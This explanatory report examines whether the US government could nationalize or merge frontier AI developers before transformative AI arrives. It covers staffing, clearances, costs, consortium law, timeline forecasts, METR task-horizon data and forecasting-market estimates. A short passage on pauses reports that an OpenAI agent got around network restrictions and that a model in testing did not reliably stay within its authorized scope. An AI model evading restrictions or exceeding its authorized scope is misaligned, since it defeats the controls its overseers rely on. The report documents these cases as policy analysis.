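The government can seize computers but cannot force civilians to work. California, where most of the leading developers are based, also does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The ability to leave gave OpenAI's staff power over its board after the board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. By November 20, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and the next day the company agreed to take him back.

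The OpenAI employees had a job offer, a popular boss and valuable shares to protect. Alder's staff might have all of these too if other developers stayed outside the merger. They would be less likely to leave if they believed that a war depended on their work, or if the merger covered every frontier developer and left them nowhere similar to go. jhallard's essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* treats engineers' unwritten know-how as one of the main issues in coercing a laboratory. If the 50 people who know how to keep a training run stable all resigned, their managers could not recover that knowledge from the documentation.

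Pay would be easier to fix. Most federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, far less than a leading AI researcher earns, but contractors run most of the national laboratories and can pay more. A contractor could run the merged project in the same way. The project would also have to replace employees' shares with something of similar value. If the government paid shareholders but offered researchers nothing, many researchers would probably leave.

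Some of the best researchers would be foreigners. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, about as many as in the United States. Some have since become citizens, but those who haven't normally can't get a security clearance, only limited access to less sensitive secrets. For citizens, the agency that vets most applicants took an average of about eight months to process a new Top Secret clearance in early 2025, excluding the slowest tenth of cases.

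Officials could grant temporary clearances in weeks, or let everyone keep working and accept a greater risk of spying. The Manhattan Project relied heavily on refugees and also employed Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who passed the bomb design to the Soviet Union. If the government removed all noncitizens on the first day, it could lose more research capacity than it gained from the merger.

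#### One code base and one training run

Alder's code would not run well on Birch's chips. Engineers would have to rewrite the parts that divide a model among thousands of processors, then check that the new version learns as well as the old one, because small numerical differences can ruin a long training run. The chips could stay where they are. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centers, though these used the same kind of chip and a network Google had built for the purpose.

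Google also provides the best-measured case of merging two AI laboratories. On April 20, 2023, it announced that it was combining Google Brain, based in California, with DeepMind. They released Gemini, their first joint flagship model, 230 days later, on December 6. The merger was easy because the laboratories had shared an owner since 2014, used the same chips and reportedly began working together on Gemini before the announcement. Nobody had forced them to merge, and few staff had to worry about security clearances.

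Alder and Birch would also have to agree on a design. Each side would have years of evidence for its own methods, and a small test doesn't always show which will work better at full size. A director with the authority to choose could settle this in weeks, but a committee of former competitors could easily take months, with thousands of chips doing less useful work in the meantime.

| Step | Likely time | Basis |
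|---|---|---|
| Switch off public access to a model | Under 5 hours | Measured at Anthropic in June 2026 |
| Copy the weights | About an hour | Arithmetic, if administrators cooperate |
| Protect the weights from a foreign state | Years | Guess |
| Find out whether the staff will stay | Days | One case, OpenAI in 2023 |
| Get new Top Secret clearances | About 8 months | Measured in 2025, excluding the slowest tenth |
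| Agree on one design | Weeks to months | Guess |
| Make the code work on both sets of chips | 2 to 6 months | Guess |
| Train a frontier model | About 3 months | Typical of past large runs |
| Release a first joint model | At least 230 days | Measured at Google, in easier conditions |

Several of these steps can overlap. For example, engineers could rewrite code while investigators vet them. If Alder and Birch took two months to choose a design, three to adapt the code and three to train the model, they would need eight months, which is close to Google's time. These guesses could be much too long or too short. AI systems that write most of a developer's code might shorten the rewriting to weeks, while a few hundred resignations could stop the project.

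### What it would cost

Buying Alder and Birch outright would cost $2 trillion. That price is realistic, since investors valued Anthropic at almost $1 trillion before its stock market debut. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year. The Senate's current defense bill comes to $1.072 trillion, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), so the two companies would cost almost as much as two years of defense spending at that level.

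Existing funds are tiny by comparison. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for all DPA purposes in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service, mostly to expand supplies of things like minerals, chemicals and missiles. Even if Congress granted the full amount and officials spent it all on the two companies, it would buy 1.5 percent of them. Spending more than $50 million from the program on one industrial shortage normally requires an act of Congress.

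A purchase differs from ordinary spending because the Treasury would own shares that it could later sell, though they might lose much of their value if researchers left. Borrowing $2 trillion at 4 percent interest would cost $80 billion a year. Congress could find that much if it were frightened enough.

The government would also have to keep paying for computers. Alder and Birch rent most of their chips, so buying the companies would not give the government ownership of the data centers. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers, and planned to spend much more in 2026. Even the 2025 figure is over three times the annual cost of a program on Apollo's scale. The government could use its allocation power to get chips for a joint project, but it would still have to pay the cloud companies for them.

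The budget calendar causes a further delay. Under the current stopgap law, the Pentagon may not start new programs or sign multiyear contracts unless the law specifically allows it, according to a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee staff. If Congress passed another stopgap through March 31 with the same rule, officials could plan a national AI project during the winter but would need a special exception to start it.

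### Would a consortium be faster than a purchase?

A consortium would leave Alder and Birch under separate owners and have them train one model together. It would avoid the $2 trillion price, and most employees would keep their jobs and shares. These advantages could make it the faster choice, though recent experience is mixed.

| Arrangement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
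| Rubber patents, 1941 | Attack on Pearl Harbor | Companies agree to share information | 12 days |
| Pandemic medical supplies, 2020 | National emergency | Voluntary agreement takes effect | 157 days |
| Munitions, 2026 | Pentagon starts work on an agreement | President authorizes it | About 9 months |
| General Motors, 2009 | Bankruptcy filing | Sale to a new company that the Treasury mostly owns | 39 days |
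| Intel stake, 2025 | Trump demands that the chief executive resign | Intel agrees to sell 9.9 percent | 15 days |

The munitions agreement is the most relevant because it relied on the DPA's current rules for voluntary agreements. In June 2026, Trump authorized the companies to cooperate in ways that might otherwise break competition law. That authorization was "nine months in the making", according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*, and Michael Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, said in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* that he had been working on the agreement since about September 2025. The war with Iran began partway through that work and used up many American missiles, yet by June the companies had only permission to start.

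The legal protection takes time because the law requires safeguards against cartels. Among other things, the attorney general must consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. The Justice Department could let Alder and Birch cooperate sooner by promising not to sue them, but state governments and customers could still sue.

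The two purchases were quick because the sellers had little reason to resist. General Motors was bankrupt, and Intel gave up only a small stake. Alder, by contrast, is healthy and worth $1 trillion. If its board resisted, the government would need a new law. Even if the board agreed, US rules require a public offer for a listed company's shares to stay open for at least 20 business days so that shareholders have time to consider it.

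A consortium would therefore probably be faster than a purchase if both developers wanted to join, mainly because the government would not have to raise the money. It would lose that advantage if a developer refused, since a voluntary agreement cannot bind a company that won't sign it. Both arrangements would still require adapting the code, choosing a design and training the model. Once that work began, a single owner could settle disputes more easily, whereas partners in a consortium might hold back their best ideas for their own products.

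Officials could save much of the nine months by preparing an agreement before a crisis. They could draft the attorney general's finding, choose a director acceptable to both companies, and have engineers test whether each developer's code runs on the other's chips. The developers would have to cooperate with the planning, and some might refuse to help design a project that could replace them.

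## Is there enough time left before transformative AI?

The shortest current forecasts predict that an AI system able to replace all of a developer's human researchers will arrive in 2027. In that case, it would already be too late to start a merger that takes 18 months. The longest forecasts predict that AI will outperform most professionals around 2050, which would leave time for several failed attempts at a merger. Forecasters disagree partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because they are predicting different events.

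### What the forecasts predict

OpenAI has set itself the goal of having an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. It uses three milestones:

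- An Automated Coder exists when a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

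Only the last of these is clearly transformative. But a Superhuman AI Researcher might produce it quickly, so a government that wants to act before transformative AI arrives would do better to aim for the earlier date.

The group's forecasts moved much earlier in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it was November 2027, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. In August, two of the three forecasters had put the Automated Coder, a much easier milestone,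 in 2029 or 2030. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, hosts forecasts for two kinds of general AI. The "weakly general" kind must pass tests that include a conversation test, school mathematics and an old video game. The stronger kind must also assemble a model car from instructions, which requires robotics. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed a panel of experts about AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The typical expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens.

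| Forecast | Event | Median or target date | Years left from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Some time in 2027 | About 1 at most |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 (80% range: January 2027 to April 2030) | 0.9 |
| OpenAI | AI researcher | March 2028 | 1.3 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | 1.7 |
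| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2029 (80% range: January 2027 to January 2050) | 2.1 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2030 (80% range: June 2027 to October 2070) | 3.1 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | 5.8 |
| FRI superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals | 2047 | About 20 |
| FRI experts, spring 2026 | AI better than most professionals | 2050 | About 23 |

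The Metaculus and FRI figures predate the evidence that changed the AI Futures forecasts in November. Some people who take that evidence seriously still think 2027 is too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

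### Task horizons and what a lag costs

Many of the short forecasts began with a measure from METR, which times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains, the time an expert needs is a strong predictor of whether a model will succeed. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

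$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log H - \log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $\beta$ is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $H$ is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured in human time, so a model with a four-hour horizon may take only ten minutes on a job that takes a person four hours, and it will fail at about half of such jobs.

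Time horizons used to double about every seven months, growing a little more than threefold each year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that on METR's plot they have recently doubled about every four months, which is eightfold growth each year. At that rate, horizons grow by a factor of $2^{m/4}$ during a lag of $m$ months.

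| Lag | Length | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks to the airport security law | 69 days | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| Technical work of merging the fictional Alder and Birch | 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| Trigger to working merger in the invented 2027 example | 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| Groves's appointment to the first nuclear test | 34 months | 360 times | 29 times |

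If a government decided as fast as Congress did in 2001, the technology would still be roughly what had alarmed it, but if merging developers took 18 months, it would be very different. Claude Mythos Preview could do four-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability on METR's tests. A 23-fold increase would raise that to more than two working weeks, and a 360-fold increase to about nine months of full-time work.

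#### Why the line may not continue

Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AI that can replace engineers, or whether any does. In April, after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he requires from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the predicted date forward by about six months.

Growth in time horizons could slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's data, argues that the fast pace will probably end in 2026 or 2027, because developers can't keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, once it takes up a large share of their computing budget. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, described the opposite view in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. An AI that has learned to plan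 and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need little extra skill to work for several months, so horizons could grow faster than exponentially.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. A horizon 23 times as long therefore doesn't mean that an AI is 23 times as capable, or 23 times as hard for a government to control. The conversion is useful for comparing lags but is little help in judging what a system can do.

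METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. In November it added longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. For example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

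Time horizons are much shorter when measured on real work inside the companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam calculated from company data that agents are 80 percent reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. If OpenAI's figure doubled every four months, after 18 months it would be about six hours, which is less than one working day. Naam also found that it grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

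### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The case for transformative AI arriving in 2027 rests mainly on signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its research that Claude leads under human supervision. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, that share rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, and AI now plays a substantial part in more than 90 percent of the company's research. But Anthropic has recorded no fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

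We can't infer how much faster the work goes from the rising share of it that AI does. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's own assessment found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR then examined internal data and interviewed staff at the company from August 12 to October 29. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

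METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

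The AI Futures group calculated from METR's figures that progress was 1.7 times as fast with AI's help as it would otherwise be. Even the group's most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. The group then projected forward in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgment predicted a Superhuman AI Researcher between July and September 2027. Projections from Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and those from employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw mostly on data from one company.

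#### How much depends on the starting point

A simpler calculation from August makes the sensitivity easy to see. Suppose AI makes engineers $u$ times as fast, and that the extra speed, $u - 1$, doubles every five months. Kokotajlo estimated that $u$ was then 2 and would have to reach about 20 for an Automated Coder. That takes

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months,}$$

which leads to May 2028. But he also cited a METR study that had found speedups of only 1.04 to 1.2, and treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Starting from there, the same formula takes about 44 months and leads to spring 2030. METR thought the study's figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

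#### Reasons to doubt the doubling

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the details could have shown other developers how to go faster. He gave commercial secrecy and safety as reasons, and both are plausible, but a government deciding whether to seize a company would still need to see the evidence.

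Anthropic may also have been catching up with competitors. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included every developer's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Naam cited the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only training compute as an explanation, and money also buys staff, data and experiments, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

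OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. Progress on its internal version of a capability index from the research group Epoch AI has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, the Russian site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17 percent faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI researchers also credited people with most of the important ideas behind the company's latest models.

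Its agents have nevertheless improved quickly. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), their estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. The agents could monitor a training run without help in 79 percent of cases, but could write the code that serves models to users in only 25 percent. The median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power to keep these agents for three months.

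Naam's short horizons and METR's acceleration can both be real. An agent that fails half its three-hour tasks is a poor replacement for an engineer, but a researcher who runs several agents at once and discards the failed attempts can still get much more done. METR found that Anthropic's gains came mainly from this kind of assistance. The larger jump that AI Futures expects would require agents that also choose the right experiments, and models have done badly on the few tests of this judgment. Transformative AI in 2027 is therefore a real possibility but not the safest assumption, and a date several years later is still quite possible.

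Even at the present pace, delay matters more for a government than it used to. If the leading developer is really working twice as fast as before, an 18-month merger would span as much progress as the developer used to make in three years.

### A simple model of the race

A small model can show how the lag and the time left interact. It is an invented illustration, and nobody has measured its inputs. Suppose triggers arrive at random, $h$ times a year on average, and each leads to consolidation with probability $q$. Consolidation takes a total lag of $L$ years, and $T$ years remain before transformative AI. A trigger then helps only if it comes within the first $T - L$ years. Successful triggers arrive at a rate of $hq$ a year, so the chance of at least one in time is

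$$P = \begin{cases} 1 - e^{-hq(T-L)} & \text{if } T > L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a trigger comes once every two years ($h = 0.5$) and leads to consolidation one time in five ($q = 0.2$). A lag of 0.1 years, about five weeks, might be enough for a seizure under existing law, while 1.5 years is closer to what a full merger would take.

| Time left | Lag of 0.1 years | Lag of 1.5 years | Lag of 1.5 years, twice as many triggers |
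|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 17% | 5% | 10% |
| 6 years | 45% | 36% | 59% |

With two years left, cutting the lag from 18 months to five weeks more than triples the chance of success, while doubling the number of triggers only about doubles it. With six years left, the same cut in lag adds just nine percentage points, and more frequent triggers help much more. How quickly officials could act therefore matters most if the AI Futures dates are right, while whether anything prompts them to act matters more if the FRI experts are right.

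Forecasts are uncertain, so a planner has to allow for several values of $T$. If one year and six years were equally likely, a merger would succeed 18 percent of the time, but only in the case where AI took six years, so preparing for a merger is partly a bet that the short forecasts are wrong.

#### Triggers that come late

In the model, triggers are equally likely every year. They may become more frequent as AI improves, because more capable agents can cause larger accidents and alarm more military leaders. If the rate starts at 0.5 a year and doubles annually, then with two years left, the fast government's chance of finishing a merger in time rises from 17 to 33 percent. The slow government's chance rises only from 5 to 6 percent, because most of the additional triggers come too late for it to finish.

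In a worse case, only the transformative system itself would convince governments to act. The model's answer would then be too high for any lag, because the trigger would come too late. Secrecy makes this case more likely. According to Inc. Russia, the UK's AI Security Institute warned the prime minister on November 30 that officials may learn late what unreleased models can do. METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher than the company's published one (1.9 times against 1.7 times on the benchmark index) because it included models that nobody outside the company could use.

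If a developer's internal results alarmed officials four months before the threshold, they could still seize the company but couldn't finish merging it with another. Reaching the threshold years later wouldn't help, because the alarm would still come only four months before it. To finish a merger in time, officials would need to get the information earlier or act faster.

#### What preparation can change

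Preparation shortens the lag, $L$. If it cut $L from 18 months to ten, the merger's chance of success with two years left would rise from 5 to 11 percent. On Kingdon's account of policy windows, a ready plan would also raise $q$. With only one year left, however, the chance of success would be below 2 percent even with a ten-month lag.

### Could developers buy more time?

Pauses and delays make $T$ longer. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. After an agent got around network restrictions on September 20, the company paused more work on its most capable models. Reuters reported a week later that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Anthropic's training delay of at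 least six weeks followed in November.

These steps added very little time. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 before the end of November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training in the summer, but The Indian Express reported that it completed three training runs for unreleased models between July and October. Shelving a release also doesn't slow a company that keeps using the model in its own research. In the probability model above, a true six-week halt with two years left before transformative AI would raise the chance of completing an 18-month merger in time from 5 to 6 percent.

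Amodei hopes for much more time, and has proposed pacing the whole industry to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work. Adding 18 months to a two-year timeline would raise the chance of the merger from 5 to 18 percent, and of a fast seizure from 17 to 29 percent. But slower development would probably also produce fewer alarming events, and governments would have less reason to take over companies they saw holding back together. The extra time would help consolidation only if officials used it to prepare.

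A slowdown would also require the companies to keep their word. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI arm supported Amodei's call, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Each company would need a way to tell whether its competitors were really slowing down. In November OpenAI published how well its models had learned to predict text during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and proposed this as a measure of pace. The measure would be fairly easy to compare between companies, but it could miss gains from later training, which have driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics.

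A government could also impose the pause itself. The AI Futures group wants an industry-wide halt followed by an international agreement, partly because it expects China to be able to steal the training methods for any Superhuman AI Researcher built soon. Ordering companies to stop a training run takes far less work than merging them. If a binding halt began within five weeks of a trigger and lasted until the developers had merged, the merger would have the same 17 percent chance as a five-week seizure with two years left. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act could be used for such a halt, but Congress has not passed the act.

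## What do forecasters expect, and how good are their numbers?

The most careful forecast gives a 34 percent chance that a US government project will build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. On public forecasting sites, estimates for related events range from 9 to 78 percent. They differ so much mainly because the questions define government control very differently, and partly because only a handful of people answered some of them.

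### A workshop in 2025

Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney organized a three-hour online workshop for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and published the results in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025). They listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy with experience in places such as the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

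Each participant first privately wrote down a forecast and their reasons. The organizers then shared everyone's answers under pseudonyms, presented data on past technologies and led a discussion. Participants then gave their final numbers. They did not have to agree, and the published results are averages.

Participants had to assume that AIR-10, the system that speeds up algorithmic research tenfold, first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. In principle, judges could test for AIR-10 by checking whether research teams using the new system produce as much in one week as other teams produce in ten weeks without modern AI. The main question was how likely a government-led project was to have built the system.

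A project counted as government-led only if the government decided whether and when to start and stop training, and also acquired the finished model and could use it as it liked. A president who could halt a company's training run but never did would not meet this definition, nor would a law that only gave the government a copy of certain models. Anderson-Samways and Delaney noted that a combination of the two could meet it. Congress could therefore create a "government-led project" without buying or merging anything, by giving the government broad power over training and a right to a copy of the model. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power is probably too narrow for this, since it covers only models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk.

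| Form of government-led project | Average forecast | What it would mean for the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | A merger, or joint work by separate companies |
| One private company under a voluntary contract | 9% | The company stays private, and its rivals stay outside |
| One government laboratory from start to finish | 4% | Possibly a seizure, if the government nationalized a company beforehand |
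| Nationalization during the project | 4% | A seizure |
| One company under legal compulsion | 3% | A seizure of control without a change of owner |
| All forms | 34% | |

Nationalization and compulsion together make up only 7 of the 34 percentage points. Even if every government laboratory had begun as a seized company, the chance of a seizure would be 11 percent. The participants thought a consortium was more likely than that, but the category is broad enough to include both a full merger of five developers and two companies that train one model together but otherwise stay separate.

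The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent, but the groups were so small that one or two people could account for much of the gap. For each answer, participants also gave a range that they were 90 percent confident contained the probability an ideal forecaster would give with all the available information. On average the range ran from 11 to 61 percent, so they were far from sure of their estimates.

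The 34 percent is also conditional on AIR-10 arriving first in the United States by 2035. If the chance of that is 70 percent, the chance of both events is about 24 percent.

### The reasons behind the 34 percent

Four participants thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could carry out a plan to build it. Four expected a supporting role for the government because officials favor free markets or lack expertise. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it, which would not count as a government-led project. One doubted that officials would notice AIR-10 at all, and wrote, "I expect labs to easily break it without any government attention."

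On the other side, three participants said a government project would become more likely if China seemed to be matching or overtaking the United States. One pointed to the government's long record in risky technologies, though another replied that such projects had become rarer since the Cold War.

The consortium came out ahead mainly because four participants thought officials would not want to pick a winner among the companies. One added that a consortium might need only coordination from the government, while most other forms would require Congress to approve huge sums. One also mentioned OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and assist it. But two participants thought rivalries would make it hard for the companies to work together.

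Three participants said the political climate ruled out nationalization. Two others thought the government would probably wait for impressive results and then take over the company, because it might not realize during training how powerful the model would be. Five said compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI.

The participants saw a 46 percent chance that, if a government-led project built AIR-10, the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would control it. Four thought a project launched for national security would naturally go to a security agency. One replied that military control might exclude foreign researchers, on whom the leading developers depend.

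Events since the workshop push the estimate in both directions. Nationalization is a little less unthinkable now that Senator Sanders and the president have both floated public stakes in AI companies. But many forecasters now expect powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time for a government project. An invented example shows how much timing can matter. Suppose a participant gave a government-led project a 10 percent chance if AIR-10 arrived within three years and a 45 percent chance if it came later. With a 30 percent chance of an early arrival, the overall forecast would be

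$$0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 45\% \approx 34\%.$$

If the participant raised the chance of an early arrival to 60 percent, the forecast would fall to 24 percent, even though their view of the government had not changed.

### What past technologies suggest

The organizers also gave participants data on 35 past American innovations in five groups, showing how often a government-led project had developed them:

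- AI systems of historical significance: 23 percent
- General-purpose technologies, which spread through the whole economy: 40 percent
- Dual-use technologies, with both beneficial and harmful applications: 57 percent
- Ambitious technologies that a scientific field had set out to build: 63 percent
- Megaprojects that cost more than 0.1 percent of national income: 78 percent

AIR-10 belongs in all five groups, so the answer depends on which similarity matters most. The organizers supplied a statistical tool that let participants choose how to weight the groups. With equal weights, it gave a 59 percent chance of a government-led project and a 90 percent interval of 21 to 88 percent.

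Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts because of this data, but few raised them by much. Differences between their first forecasts accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in their final ones. The participants had some reason not to rely heavily on the 59 percent figure. Governments may lead megaprojects largely because nobody else can pay for them, but AI companies are already raising money on that scale. Most of the data also comes from successful inventions, so it provides little evidence of how often a government starts a project and fails to finish it first.

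Anderson-Samways had also compiled a list of about 28 important innovations from 1886 to 2023, which gives a lower starting point. The US government controlled 28 percent of them, if control means being able to make at least half of the important decisions about development and use. The share was 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War and 19 percent in peacetime. It was 38 percent for projects that would cost over $1 billion at today's scale and 24 percent for cheaper ones. Allowing for AI's high cost or for a new cold war raises the estimate to only about 30 percent. The government controlled three of just eight expensive projects, so reclassifying one of them would change the 38 percent to 25 or 50 percent.

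The classifications are debatable. The airplane counts as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, yet Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman built aircraft for the government during the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also counts as private, although the US government started, directed and mostly funded the Human Genome Project. (The workshop excluded the genome project because it was an international effort.) The airplane's label can be defended on the grounds that it describes the moment of invention, and nobody knows which stage of AI development will prove decisive.

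For a government takeover, though, what happens after the invention matters more than who invented it. Private companies already lead AI, so the question is whether the state will step in once it sees how powerful the technology has become. A count of who invented past technologies can help predict who builds the first AIR-10, but it is a poor guide to what happens to the company afterward. For example, it would include the Wright brothers' private invention of the airplane, but not the government's later control of much of the aircraft industry in wartime.

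### What the forecasting sites ask

Metaculus, which collects forecasts without betting, asks whether the group that builds the first AGI will belong to a nationalized organization. The forecast was 12 percent in late 2024, with 69 forecasters. Another question asks whether that group will be part of a government project. That forecast was 10 percent in early 2025 and, according to Metaculus' question list, 11 percent in the second half of 2026, with 97 forecasters. A nationalized organization would normally count as a government project too, so nationalization should have the lower forecast, but its forecast is slightly higher. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it suggests that the forecasters did not compare their answers closely.

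These figures are about a third of the workshop's 34 percent. The Metaculus questions cover every country and do not require AGI to arrive by 2035. Their forecasters may also define a government project more narrowly. Without the consortium and the private contractor, the workshop's total falls to 11 percent, the same as on Metaculus. That may be a coincidence, but it suggests the two groups could disagree more about what counts as a government project than about what Washington will do. In July 2025, forecasters on a related question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), gave governments 15 percent and for-profit companies 76 percent.

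Another Metaculus question, posted in 2020, is *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* The median date was May 2028 in December 2024, with 71 forecasters, and November 2027 in October 2025. In the second half of 2026 it was February 2028, with 91 forecasters. By then, the site's median date for the first general AI system had moved up to November 2030. Forecasters expect such a project to begin almost three years before general AI, yet give government projects only an 11 percent chance of building it first. Different people answered the two questions, but the forecasts are compatible, because a private company could still build general AI first after a government launched a project.

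Manifold is a site where people bet play money, mostly on questions that other users write. Its traders have put the chance of nationalization much higher. In January 2025 they gave a 42 percent chance that the United States would nationalize a top AI laboratory by 2030, according to a list beside *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized in the US?* By June 2026 the figure was 65 percent, with 39 forecasters, according to *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?*, a copy of the question on another site, CoinRithm. That page also listed bets on whether Americans would regain access to Fable 5 before June 20, so the 65 percent seems to date from when a government directive was keeping Anthropic's newest models offline, and it may have fallen since.

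Another Manifold question, *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, stood at only 23 percent in September 2025, with nine traders. In November 2025, sixty traders on *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* gave governments a 9 percent chance. If nobody reaches human-level AGI by 2030, that question resolves in favor of whoever has made the most progress.

One question, Manifold's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*, explicitly counts a forced merger. It resolves "yes" if either government puts at least $10 billion into a single AI project, nationalizes a large laboratory worth more than that, or forces several to merge. In April 2026, seven traders gave this a 42 percent chance by 2027 and 77 percent by 2030. The share of those figures that reflects a forced merger is unknown but probably small, because a $10 billion investment is far easier to arrange.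 Anthropic raised more than $60 billion in one funding round this year.

### Does "soft nationalization" already exist?

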